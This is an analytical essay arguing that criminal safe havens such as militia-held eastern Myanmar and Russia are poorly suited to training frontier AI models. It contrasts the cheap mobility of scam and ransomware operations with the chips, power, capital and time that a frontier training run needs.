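# Why criminal safe havens are poorly suited to training frontier AI models

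## Criminal safe havens, frontier training and the question between them

A criminal safe haven is a territory whose rulers knowingly let criminals work there, for money or political use, without running the criminal business themselves. The host, whose tolerance makes the place safe, may be a national government, a corrupt official or an armed group. Russia, which leaves many extortion gangs alone, and the militia-held borderlands of eastern Myanmar are well-known examples. Frontier training means building an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, which only a handful of companies can do. Some researchers want governments to ban or license frontier training, and a business that becomes illegal in one place often looks for another. If criminals can run fraud and extortion from safe havens for years, perhaps someone could train a forbidden model there too.

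### What a host supplies

A host mostly offers criminals protection from the law. Its police make no arrests, its courts hand nobody over to foreign prosecutors, and its soldiers or officials keep raiders off the premises. Van Benthem and Radu (2025), in *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law*, find that most ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data until the victim pays, work from such places, and that this hampers ordinary police work against them. Refusing to extradite matters as much as refusing to arrest, because a country that extradites the criminals on its soil is not much of a haven. Scam operators moved from Cambodia to Madagascar, which extradited 148 Chinese nationals to China, according to The Standard's *Scam centres relocated from Cambodia operate in Madagascar*.

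Hosts supply little beyond protection. In Karen State, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, the central government leaves much of the territory unpoliced, and a militia called the Karen National Army controls part of it. The U.S. Treasury reported in May 2025 that the militia leases land to organised crime groups, sells them utilities, guards their compounds and supports smuggling and human trafficking. A deputy commander described a smaller role in IntelliNews' *US sanctions Karen National Army leader, two sons over cyber scams*, saying "we just lease the land". Both accounts describe the militia as a landlord, and neither mentions it providing any technology. The capital comes from elsewhere. In November 2025 the U.S. Treasury (2025) described a Thai company, Trans Asia, as a front through which crime groups based in China invest in scam centres, some of them on land leased from the militia.

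The protection is also not guaranteed to last. In February 2025 the militia, still widely known by its old name, Border Guard Force, was itself detaining scam workers in a crackdown that DW pictured. That October Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds in the area, as a photograph in Khaosod English's *U.S. Sanctions Thai Company Tied to Myanmar Scam Operations* (2025) shows.

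Russia is a different sort of haven, because the state there could arrest the criminals and often chooses not to. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, calls the shelter "conditional, selective, and governed by state interests rather than law". About a week after American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex, an exchange they accused of laundering ransom money, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. Yet Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four members of the Trickbot gang whom German police had named and the EU had put on its most-wanted list. Leaked chats suggest that senior figures in that circle did favours for the intelligence services or paid them. The report treats all this as indication, not proof, but a gang following these events would struggle to predict how long its own protection would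 last.

A state that runs the project itself is not a haven in this sense. Van Benthem and Radu give the example of North Korea, which sponsored the Lazarus Group, the hackers behind a worldwide ransomware attack. Such a government pays for the work and directs it, so the group no longer faces the danger that its host will turn on it. The boundary can blur, since some Russian gangs have apparently taken tasks from intelligence officers, but a useful test is who funds and directs the business. The arguments below about havens concern territories where the state cannot enforce its laws or tolerates the criminals there. A secret state programme to train a frontier model would be a separate problem, with different weak points.

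### How developers make a model and run it

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next. The developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

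Fine-tuning here means further, much smaller training that someone does later, at modest expense, to adapt a finished model, for instance to read X-rays. Developers of leading models now get much of their progress from training after the pretraining stage, which can also require a lot of computing. When a company does this work to produce a new frontier model, it counts as part of the frontier training run rather than fine-tuning.

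Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do this without asking the developer. Some developers publish their models' weights for download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they cannot recall these open-weight models afterwards.

The specialised chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point for comparing them. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of operations it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which measures the speed of the hardware in operations per second.

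An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts this at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in its *Methodology*, which is the chip's peak rate on the 8-bit numbers that most frontier training now uses. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). A single H100 running constantly at its peak rate would need about 8,000 years to do this. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month at that rate, or two months at half of it.

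### Sunk cost and the cost of moving

Sunk cost is money that a business cannot recover if it has to leave. It can be small, such as a month's rent paid in advance, or large, such as a concrete foundation with a power line running to it. The cost of moving includes sunk cost, whatever the business must buy again at the new site, and the time it loses before it is working again.

A data centre is much harder to relocate than a fraud operation run mainly on laptops and phones. Epoch AI estimates that data centres have a capital cost of $38 billion for each gigawatt of power that reaches the computing equipment. About $26 billion of that buys servers and networks, which the owner could in principle move by lorry if allowed to take them across the border. The other $12 billion goes on the facility, the land and the utility works, which would have to be left behind.

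### Why a ban raises the question

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold set in total FLOP and require official approval for a band of smaller runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "pause button" that works mainly by restricting access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder version, in which companies would notify their government before a frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need permission to start.

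These ideas are still disputed. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) followed with proposals for domestic limits in *How to pace the US frontier*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants to pace the frontier but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take years of slowdown. That is longer than America's lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international deal.

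Any such deal must account for the places it does not reach. Scher and colleagues say a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if America and China agreed to halt without global enforcement, the next developer might catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Criminal safe havens are an obvious place to look for gaps in enforcement, since their hosts already make money by ignoring other countries' laws.

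*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, is a good statement of the case that AI will move offshore. Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst, compares AI with dirty money because both cross borders almost instantly, are hard to find and seize, and do well where rules differ between countries. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with false stories. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey, and no single regulator sees the whole arrangement. Nussbaum also points to ships, which owners register in Panama or Liberia to escape costly safety and labour rules, even though a ship is huge and easy to track. If regulators struggle to control ships, Nussbaum reasons, they will struggle more with software.

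Tshilidzi Marwala also warns, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to a more lenient country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that computing companies already tend to move where power is cheap and obstacles are few. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supports a halt and wrote the treaty proposal, concedes that a few researchers who moved abroad could disproportionately help a programme outside the agreement. Its main reply is that most such programmes would still lack the chips.

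The offshoring view is right about a good deal, and the fight against money laundering gives good reason to doubt that AI rules will hold everywhere. But the view is weaker as a prediction of where frontier training would go. The firm in Nussbaum's example is using a text generator, not training a new one at the frontier, and the essay grants that the best systems were still large and expensive, though it expects smaller ones to spread. The countries in the example also have working courts and lawful trade with the rest of the world. If such a country stayed outside a treaty, it could be a serious gap, but it would not be a criminal safe haven, and little of the evidence about havens would apply to it. The comparison with ships is also looser than it seems, because a ship registered in Panama can spend its working life elsewhere, whereas a data centre needs protection where it stands.

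### The argument

The case against havens as a home for frontier training has four premises:

1. Havens suit businesses that can leave quickly.
2. Frontier training needs accelerators, electricity, cooling and engineers in quantity, and it needs them to keep working together for a long time.
3. Havens can neither supply these things nor protect them for long.
4. No cheaper route gives the same result, whether by shrinking the training run, spreading it over many sites or renting the computing elsewhere.

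If all four hold, criminal safe havens are poorly suited to frontier training. This does not show that training there is impossible, and a rich enough outsider with a patient enough host might still try.

The fourth premise is the one most exposed to technical change. Belfield bases a whole scheme of governance on the assumption that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, and says the scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms or advances in distributed training (one model trained across several separate sites) broke that assumption. The third premise could be defended unfairly by relabelling. If a host became so keen on a project that it paid for the power station and the chips itself, it would become the owner of a state-run project, but that change of label should not count as a success for the argument. Whether any host is likely to do this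 is an empirical question.

A second claim is that havens are better suited to running and adapting models that someone else has trained. A criminal group that has the weights can skip pretraining, though it still needs enough hardware for inference and perhaps some fine-tuning. The weights are a file that the group can copy and take with it when it leaves.

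## Why scam and ransomware businesses can move cheaply

The argument against training frontier AI models in criminal havens starts from the premise that havens suit businesses that can leave quickly. Scam operations and ransomware gangs are the best-documented businesses in today's havens. Governments have recently forced many of them to move, so there is now fairly good evidence about what they take, what they abandon and how soon they resume work.

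### What a scam operation needs

An online scam operation needs people to message or phone victims, devices, an internet connection, lists of targets, scripts, a place to work and a way to launder the proceeds. It needs no specialised equipment. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, estimates that setting up a team of 15 in Vietnam costs less than $4,000, or about $270 per person.

*Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that estimate and explains why the price is so low. Founders once had to understand money laundering, break into databases to steal account details and build a team from nothing. Now they can buy laundering services, stolen data and scripts from Chinese businesses on the messaging app Telegram, and get phones and computers second-hand. Hieu's figure is one person's estimate and can hardly cover many months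 of rent and wages, but even ten times that amount would be roughly the price of a new car.

Most of these inputs are easy to carry. Scripts and victim lists are files, and phones and laptops fit in a van. In October 2026, police in Thanh Hoa province in Vietnam charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over romance scams aimed at people in Japan, the United States and several other countries. According to the indictment, the group had been renting a hotel since June and had brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. Police think the group took nearly $2 million from its victims.

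Skilled workers are harder to replace than phones, but they can move too. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed 4,991 scam job advertisements on Telegram, told Le that "the scams follow you home", meaning that operations often reopen in their workers' own countries. Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group that studies the industry, has seen more people posting CVs that list the scam teams they have managed and the markets they have targeted. A boss who loses one workforce can hire another through such ads and CVs, or from the thousands of workers the Cambodian raids left stranded without money or papers.

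Le lists Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Georgia, Croatia and Nigeria as new locations, and Ugandan survivors described Chinese bosses recruiting for Madagascar with large joining bonuses. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime between January and May 2026. Authorities and researchers there blamed syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar, and thought relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and fairly weak enforcement had attracted them. A small scam operation apparently needs little more than these conditions and can run for a while without a host.

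A scam or ransomware business may not be able to do without a protector for long. The Thanh Hoa group avoided local victims to escape notice and hired no local staff, except perhaps the one Vietnamese accused, yet police caught it within about four months. Moving takes little money or equipment, but a business that leaves its protector behind runs a greater risk of arrest.

### Who owns the compounds

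Scam compounds are large and costly, which seems to contradict the claim that scam businesses can move cheaply. OPB's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) describes one with 157 buildings that housed at least 10,000 people by the Thai military's estimate. It had dormitories, villas and several regional Chinese restaurants. Scammers would lose a lot of money by leaving if they had paid for all of this.

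Scam companies usually operate from buildings that somebody else paid for. Developers tend to build a whole property and lease the space inside to various companies, as Wu (2025) explains in *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry*. Smaller operations rent a house or one floor of an ordinary office building. Only 29 of the 157 buildings on the Thai-Cambodian border contained scam companies and their offices, and most of the others were housing.

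The best view of the finances comes from Royal Hill, a casino compound in the Cambodian border town of O'Smach. Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* describes a March 2024 lease in which the casino let three buildings to a Chinese national for two years at $200,000 a month. A building in an upmarket part of Phnom Penh, about as large as the biggest of the three, was on offer for $25,000 a month. The tenant was paying well over twice what three such buildings would cost in the capital. The lease gives no reason for the difference, but landlords who ask no questions can presumably charge more. Reuters found no evidence that the casino's owner, Lim Heng Group, took a direct part in the fraud.

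Individual gangs at Royal Hill paid much less. Financial statements from the site show that its managers charged tenants several thousand dollars a month, and some gangs were behind with the rent. The gangs left in haste after Thai forces bombed the compound in December 2025, during a short border conflict. Reuters reporters walked through the ruins two months later and found scripts, files on victims, counterfeit $100 notes and rooms that imitated Singaporean and Australian police offices (*Exclusive-Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud*, 2026). A gang could set up such rooms again with a printer and some furniture.

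When a scam business moves out of rented premises, the landlord is left with the empty building. In Burma News International's *Shwe Kokko Experiences Drop in Tenants Following Closure of Online Scam Operations*, a resident of Shwe Kokko, a large scam town in eastern Myanmar, said that room rents fell from 7,000 baht to 3,000 after three online businesses closed, and that the rooms still went unrented. This account concerns workers' lodgings more than offices, but property owners bear the loss in either case. Those owners can include the host. Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) traces a 20 per cent stake in the Shwe Kokko development to the Karen National Army.

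Some owners are also operators. Amnesty International has found casino owners "in direct control" of at least a dozen Cambodian scam centres, and American prosecutors accuse Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, of directing compounds himself. His lawyers deny any wrongdoing. An owner who also runs a compound has far more to lose than a tenant. After Cambodia handed Chen to China in January 2026, scam companies moved out of the country, according to researchers and former workers interviewed for NPR's *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (2026).

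The buildings are also fairly quick to replace. Justice For Myanmar found satellite images of large office blocks south of the border town of Myawaddy that builders had finished within months. Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* reports that in July 2026, after the army had warned another militia to expel its scammers, residents of Payathonzu, further south, saw hundreds of workers putting up new compounds around the clock on generator power. An office block for people with laptops needs no special construction, and a gang that cannot wait for one can work from a hotel.

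### Cambodia's crackdown

Cambodia is the largest recent example of a host government turning against scam compounds. After years of foreign pressure, it launched a nationwide campaign against them in July 2025. On 27 August 2026 Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge, told foreign diplomats that no online scam compounds remained in the country.

Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) gives a much less favourable account of the campaign's first ten months. Its researchers identified 86 compounds and found evidence of state intervention at only 24 of them, with mass escapes or releases at seven more. An intervention means that police or other officials entered the compound to rescue people, make arrests or investigate, whether or not the compound closed. At three of the 24 sites, survivors' accounts or rescue records showed that abuses continued afterwards.

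The 86 sites were scam compounds at some time between 2022 and 2026. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) describes all of them as operating in April 2026, which goes further than Amnesty's wording. The 24 is a minimum, because Amnesty relied on news reports, survivors' testimony and videos whose locations it could confirm, and it accepts that police probably visited other sites without publicity. The government rejected the report as "selective, one-sided".

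The government's figures are larger. By late August its forces had investigated 793 suspected locations and detained nearly 30,000 people, according to Cambodge Mag's *Cambodia*. They carried out crackdowns at 624 of them. The suspects had fled the other 169, more than a fifth of the total, before police arrived.

Amnesty documented at least four occasions on which managers of scam compounds moved people to avoid a raid. Survivors' testimony suggests that police had warned them. In early 2026, managers at a compound in Chrey Thum, which the authorities had investigated in August 2022, told a captive whom Amnesty calls Winta that police were coming and that she had to get into a car. A vehicle with military number plates led the group across the country to another compound near Poipet, where Winta's captors beat her and kept her handcuffed. The move was easy for the managers because they could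 force their staff to come and had help from someone with access to official vehicles.

Amnesty's research ended in April and the minister spoke in August, so both accounts could be true, and large compounds may well have closed over the summer. But outsiders cannot check the minister's claim, because the government has published few details of the places it shut and police have arrested journalists who covered the subject. Jacob Sims, a specialist in the region's organised crime quoted in Reuters' *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026), accepts that pressure has disrupted the big compounds but warns that this does not mean the networks behind them are gone. Le found that a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia was still carrying advertisements in late October.

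The government and its critics agree that criminal groups have shifted to small, scattered operations. According to the minister's statement, these groups now work from guesthouses, condominiums, rented houses, vehicles and coffee shops. Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst, had described much the same trend in a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times carried in June. A business that can keep running from a coffee shop has very little fixed equipment.

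This evidence is biased towards businesses that survived, though, because scammers who reopen elsewhere advertise for staff and get arrested, while those who give up leave no trace. Nobody knows what share of the Cambodian businesses survived. AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reports the minister's statement that some 290,000 foreigners had left the country voluntarily by June. Many of them were presumably trained staff. The crackdown shows that scam businesses can restart at low cost, but it probably also ended many of them.

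### The Thai power cut

Compounds also need electricity, and for years those in eastern Myanmar bought it from Thailand. On 5 February 2025 the Thai government cut off five supply points along the border, which served Myawaddy, Tachileik and Payathonzu, and also stopped internet service and fuel deliveries. The Provincial Electricity Authority had been delivering 20.37 megawatts through those points, about a fiftieth of a gigawatt, and earning roughly $1.4 million a month. Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar's scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reports that the electricity supplied whole towns as well as the compounds around them.

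The scam businesses were ready when Thailand cut the power. A resident of Payathonzu had seen big generators arriving for two days, and on the day of the cut the scam centres there ran on them while locally owned businesses stopped. The Nation's *Thailand cuts power, fuel and internet supply to parts of Myanmar* (2025) quotes the resident as saying that "the town's people are in trouble". Tachileik had power again by 5 p.m., through a connection to Laos. In Shwe Kokko, a Radio Free Asia reporter found business as usual that night, although about 40 per cent of the lights were off at 8 p.m., according to Thai Newsroom's *Tachileik still brightly lit but scam centre dimmer* (2025).

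Running the generators was expensive. Couriers crossed into Thailand to buy more generators and smuggle diesel, which sold in Myawaddy for about $2 a litre, double the Thai price, according to The Diplomat's *ASEAN Dithers as Scam Syndicates in Myanmar Bypass Thai Energy Cuts* (2025). A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so fuel alone cost about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. Thailand had been charging around 10 cents, assuming the border areas used their full supply. Scammers could pay five times as much for electricity because they used so little of it for each dollar they stole.

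An earlier attempt had failed in a similar way. In 2023 Thailand cut power to Shwe Kokko and the area around KK Park, but the compounds in both places switched to generators. Justice For Myanmar compared satellite images from December 2022 and December 2024 and counted more than a hundred new structures at Shwe Kokko, where the lights at night also grew brighter. Pinkaew Laungaramsri, an anthropologist at Chiang Mai University, blames both the scammers' backup power and poor coordination among Thai institutions. The militia and some Thai officials also earned money from the trade and wanted the electricity back on. Brunwasser's *Final crackdown?* reports this explanation.

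The 2025 measures went further and did more damage. Thailand banned exports of fuel, generators, solar panels, batteries and other goods, and local people told Brunwasser that the fuel ban had the biggest effect. Some scam businesses in Shwe Kokko closed, and about 7,000 people were able to leave the compounds in the weeks that followed. The Star's *Portable internet helps Asia scam centres bypass blackouts* (2025) credits the blackout operation for their release. Thai and Chinese officials were also putting direct pressure on Myanmar's army and the militias at the time, so the electricity cut was probably not the only cause.

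The operators then found ways around the restrictions, including putting Starlink satellite dishes on their roofs and balconies. The Nation's *Myanmar Scammers Adopt Starlink in Bid to Evade Internet Blackout* reports that a senior Thai police officer, Thatchai Pitaneelabutr, admitted that smuggled dishes and fuel were badly undermining the cuts. He said as many as 100,000 people might still be working in the call centres. Later in 2025, the American documentary series Frontline reported on satellite images of 21 compounds around Myawaddy that the research group C4ADS had examined. Fourteen showed building work since January, and solar panels had begun to appear.

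Losing grid power was a minor problem for a scam compound, which could mostly replace it by buying generators. If a generator failed, the staff lost an hour of messages and resumed their conversations when the power returned.

### Ransomware and rented servers

Ransomware gangs have even less to move. A core group usually writes and maintains the malicious software, and freelance intruders called affiliates use it to break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. They can all work from home in different cities, and an affiliate whose group collapses can use the same skills in another.

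They buy much of the rest from outside suppliers. In July 2026 the American government sanctioned First VPN, a service that hid its customers' internet connections, and a man who sold tools for disguising ransomware as harmless software. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* names ransomware groups among First VPN's customers. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the service had appeared in virtually all its recent cybercrime investigations, according to CyberScoop.

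Gangs also need servers to control their software and publish stolen files, and they generally rent these too. Bulletproof hosting firms rent out servers and ignore complaints from victims and requests from police. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* lists the well-known ransomware groups LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta among the customers of Media Land, a Russian host. If police seize a rented server, the gang loses whatever was on it but can rent another elsewhere. Hosting firms have more to lose, because they have equipment, contracts and blocks of internet addresses, but they too have recovered quickly from sanctions.

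The United States sanctioned a Russian hosting company called Aeza Group on 1 July 2025 for serving ransomware gangs and other criminals. On 10 July a company called Hypercore received a new network number, which other networks use to route traffic to it. By 20 July, less than three weeks after the sanctions, some of Aeza's internet addresses had begun moving to Hypercore's network, which already held more than 2,100 addresses. Silent Push, a security firm that spotted the move, thought it was either a rebranding of Aeza or a handover to a close partner. In November, about four months after the move began, the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as a front for Aeza, The Record reported.

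Stark Industries, a host whose customers included Russian state hackers and a criminal group called FIN7, started even earlier. The EU sanctioned it on 20 May 2025, but Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) dates the first transfers of its Russian infrastructure to 10 April. On 8 May the press reported, based on leaked documents, that sanctions on its owners were coming. The business then renamed itself THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans, and continued with "minimal disruption". KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) dates the name change to 24 June, about five weeks after the sanctions.

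Both firms escaped mainly by registering companies and reassigning internet addresses, which can be done without moving any hardware. Researchers found that THE.Hosting was still using the same hardware as Stark, which left the business exposed to a physical raid. On 22 May 2026, a year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators raided data centres in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk, arrested two men and seized 800 servers, according to Webhosting.today (2026).

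## How much computing, electricity and cooling a frontier training run needs

A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 18,000 servers, each with eight accelerators, all working on the same job for months. That is far more than the 800 servers Dutch investigators seized. Published figures for chips and power are good enough to test the physical part of the second premise, that frontier training needs a lot of equipment working together for a long time.

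### Chips, megawatts and dollars for one run

This estimate starts from the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. An H100 chip can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. Its average rate is lower because it spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. A well-run large job might average 40 per cent of the peak. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes only 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, because the H800 chips in its calculation move data more slowly than H100s.

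At 40 per cent, the work comes to:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.26 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 351 million chip-hours

A developer who wants to finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, therefore needs about 146,000 chips. The developer could instead use half as many for 200 days and pay the same for chip-hours, but the model would be further behind its rivals when it came out.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts an H100's share of its server's power at 1,275 watts, or 1,453 watts with the network and other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add at least another fifth, but Epoch AI finds that a training run draws only about three quarters of its peak power on average. Each chip therefore averages about 1.3 kilowatts with cooling included. Multiplied by the number of chips, that is 190 megawatts for the whole run, though the supply has to cover the peak of about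 250 megawatts.

At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price for an H100, the run costs about $0.7 billion.

Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million chip-hours and $490 million. If its figures for operations and hours are both right, each chip did more operations per second than the calculation above assumes, perhaps because some of the training used 8-bit numbers. But the inputs rest mostly on vague public statements by xAI, so a gap this large is unsurprising. The table shows both estimates and a run ten times larger.

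| | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of peak | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 351 million | 246 million | 3.5 billion |
| H100s needed for 100 days | 146,000 | 103,000 | 1.46 million |
| Average power at 1.3 kW per chip | 190 MW | 133 MW | 1,900 MW |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $7 billion |

The last column is hypothetical, because nobody has documented a run larger than Grok 4's. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so on that trend the largest runs would be ten times the size of Grok 4's by about the end of 2026. The run for its successor, Grok 5, may be one of them. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Elon Musk described models of 6 trillion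 and 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) in training in April 2026. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December. The size of a run also depends on how much data the model learns from and how many of its parameters are active at once, so it cannot be calculated from the number of parameters alone.

Rental prices also understate how much money a developer in a haven would need. A cloud company can charge $2 an hour because it spreads the cost of its equipment over several years and many customers. A developer who had to build a site for 146,000 H100s would pay about $8 billion, based on Epoch AI's usual figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. That is more than ten times the rental bill, and the developer would need the money before the run began.

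### The largest sites

In late November 2026 the five largest AI data centres known to Epoch AI were all in the United States. The power figures below cover the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
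| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

For scale, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 gets more computing from each megawatt than it would with H100s, because its chips are newer. Even so, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations would occupy nearly the whole site for 100 days.

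Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the cost of the site at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At the same cost per megawatt, the site would cost about $47 billion at its November size. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 megawatts and a cost of $58 billion in early 2027.

The site also went up unusually quickly. Workers began clearing land at the end of February 2025, next to an existing building. By mid-October the first 239 megawatts were running, and by mid-June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI allows about 150 days to fit out the rooms, install the racks and connect the network before operation begins.

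The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI. If that trend held, an operator who needed two years to build a site equal to today's largest would finish when the largest site had about ten times as much computing capacity. China has trouble keeping up, even with far more money and electricity than any criminal haven. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

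These sites are bigger than a single training run requires, though. Colossus 2 was training seven models at once in April 2026, and SpaceXAI rents part of it to Anthropic. The older Memphis site where xAI trained Grok 4 is a better guide to the minimum. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that the site now holds 276,000 H100-equivalents, uses 340 megawatts for computing and cost $12.9 billion. A haven would need something like half of that site to match the frontier of mid-2025, and probably several times the whole site to match the frontier of late 2026.

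### Experiments and failed attempts

The final run is only the last step in making a frontier model. Before it, developers train many smaller models to find out which designs and mixtures of data work. They also use existing models to generate training data, and they train some models they never release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before spending heavily on a long run.

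Denain and Wu estimate how much of the total this preparation takes up by calculating what share of each company's spending on research and development computing went to final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to final runs for the models it released. The shares were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose their spending.

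If these shares applied to the $0.7 billion run above, the developer's whole research bill would be between $3 billion and $7 billion. The shares measure spending, and the gap between the final run and all research is probably smaller in computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a site just large enough for the final run has no room for the research that makes the run worth doing. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and roughly half of its computing that year went to research and training.

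A developer in a haven could save some of this by copying. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a company can train its own model on the answers of a better one. Denain and Wu suggest that such copying might explain MiniMax's higher share, because Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai, which also trails the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether copying explains the difference.

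Copying also helps less with the practical side of a large run. A team has to learn how its own chips, network and software behave together, usually from runs that fail. Large sites make this easier by shortening each attempt. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, originally took 90 to 100 days to train. A developer with one small site might get only one or two full-scale attempts a year, and a serious mistake in the training recipe could waste most of them.

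### Why the power must be steady

The chips in a training run work in synchronized steps, each usually lasting seconds. In each step, every chip takes a share of the data, or holds a part of the model, and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results and update the weights. No chip can start the next step early, because each step depends on the last. If one chip fails, all the others normally have to stop.

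To limit the work lost when a machine fails, developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights and the other numbers the training program needs to continue. After a fault, engineers replace or bypass the broken machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

Faults are common even in a good data centre. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of them. Meta still used more than 90 per cent of the time for training, because it had automated most of the recovery. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 146,000 H100s would stop every 20 minutes or so. Newer systems can do better, but an unreliable power supply would add to the interruptions engineers already have to handle.

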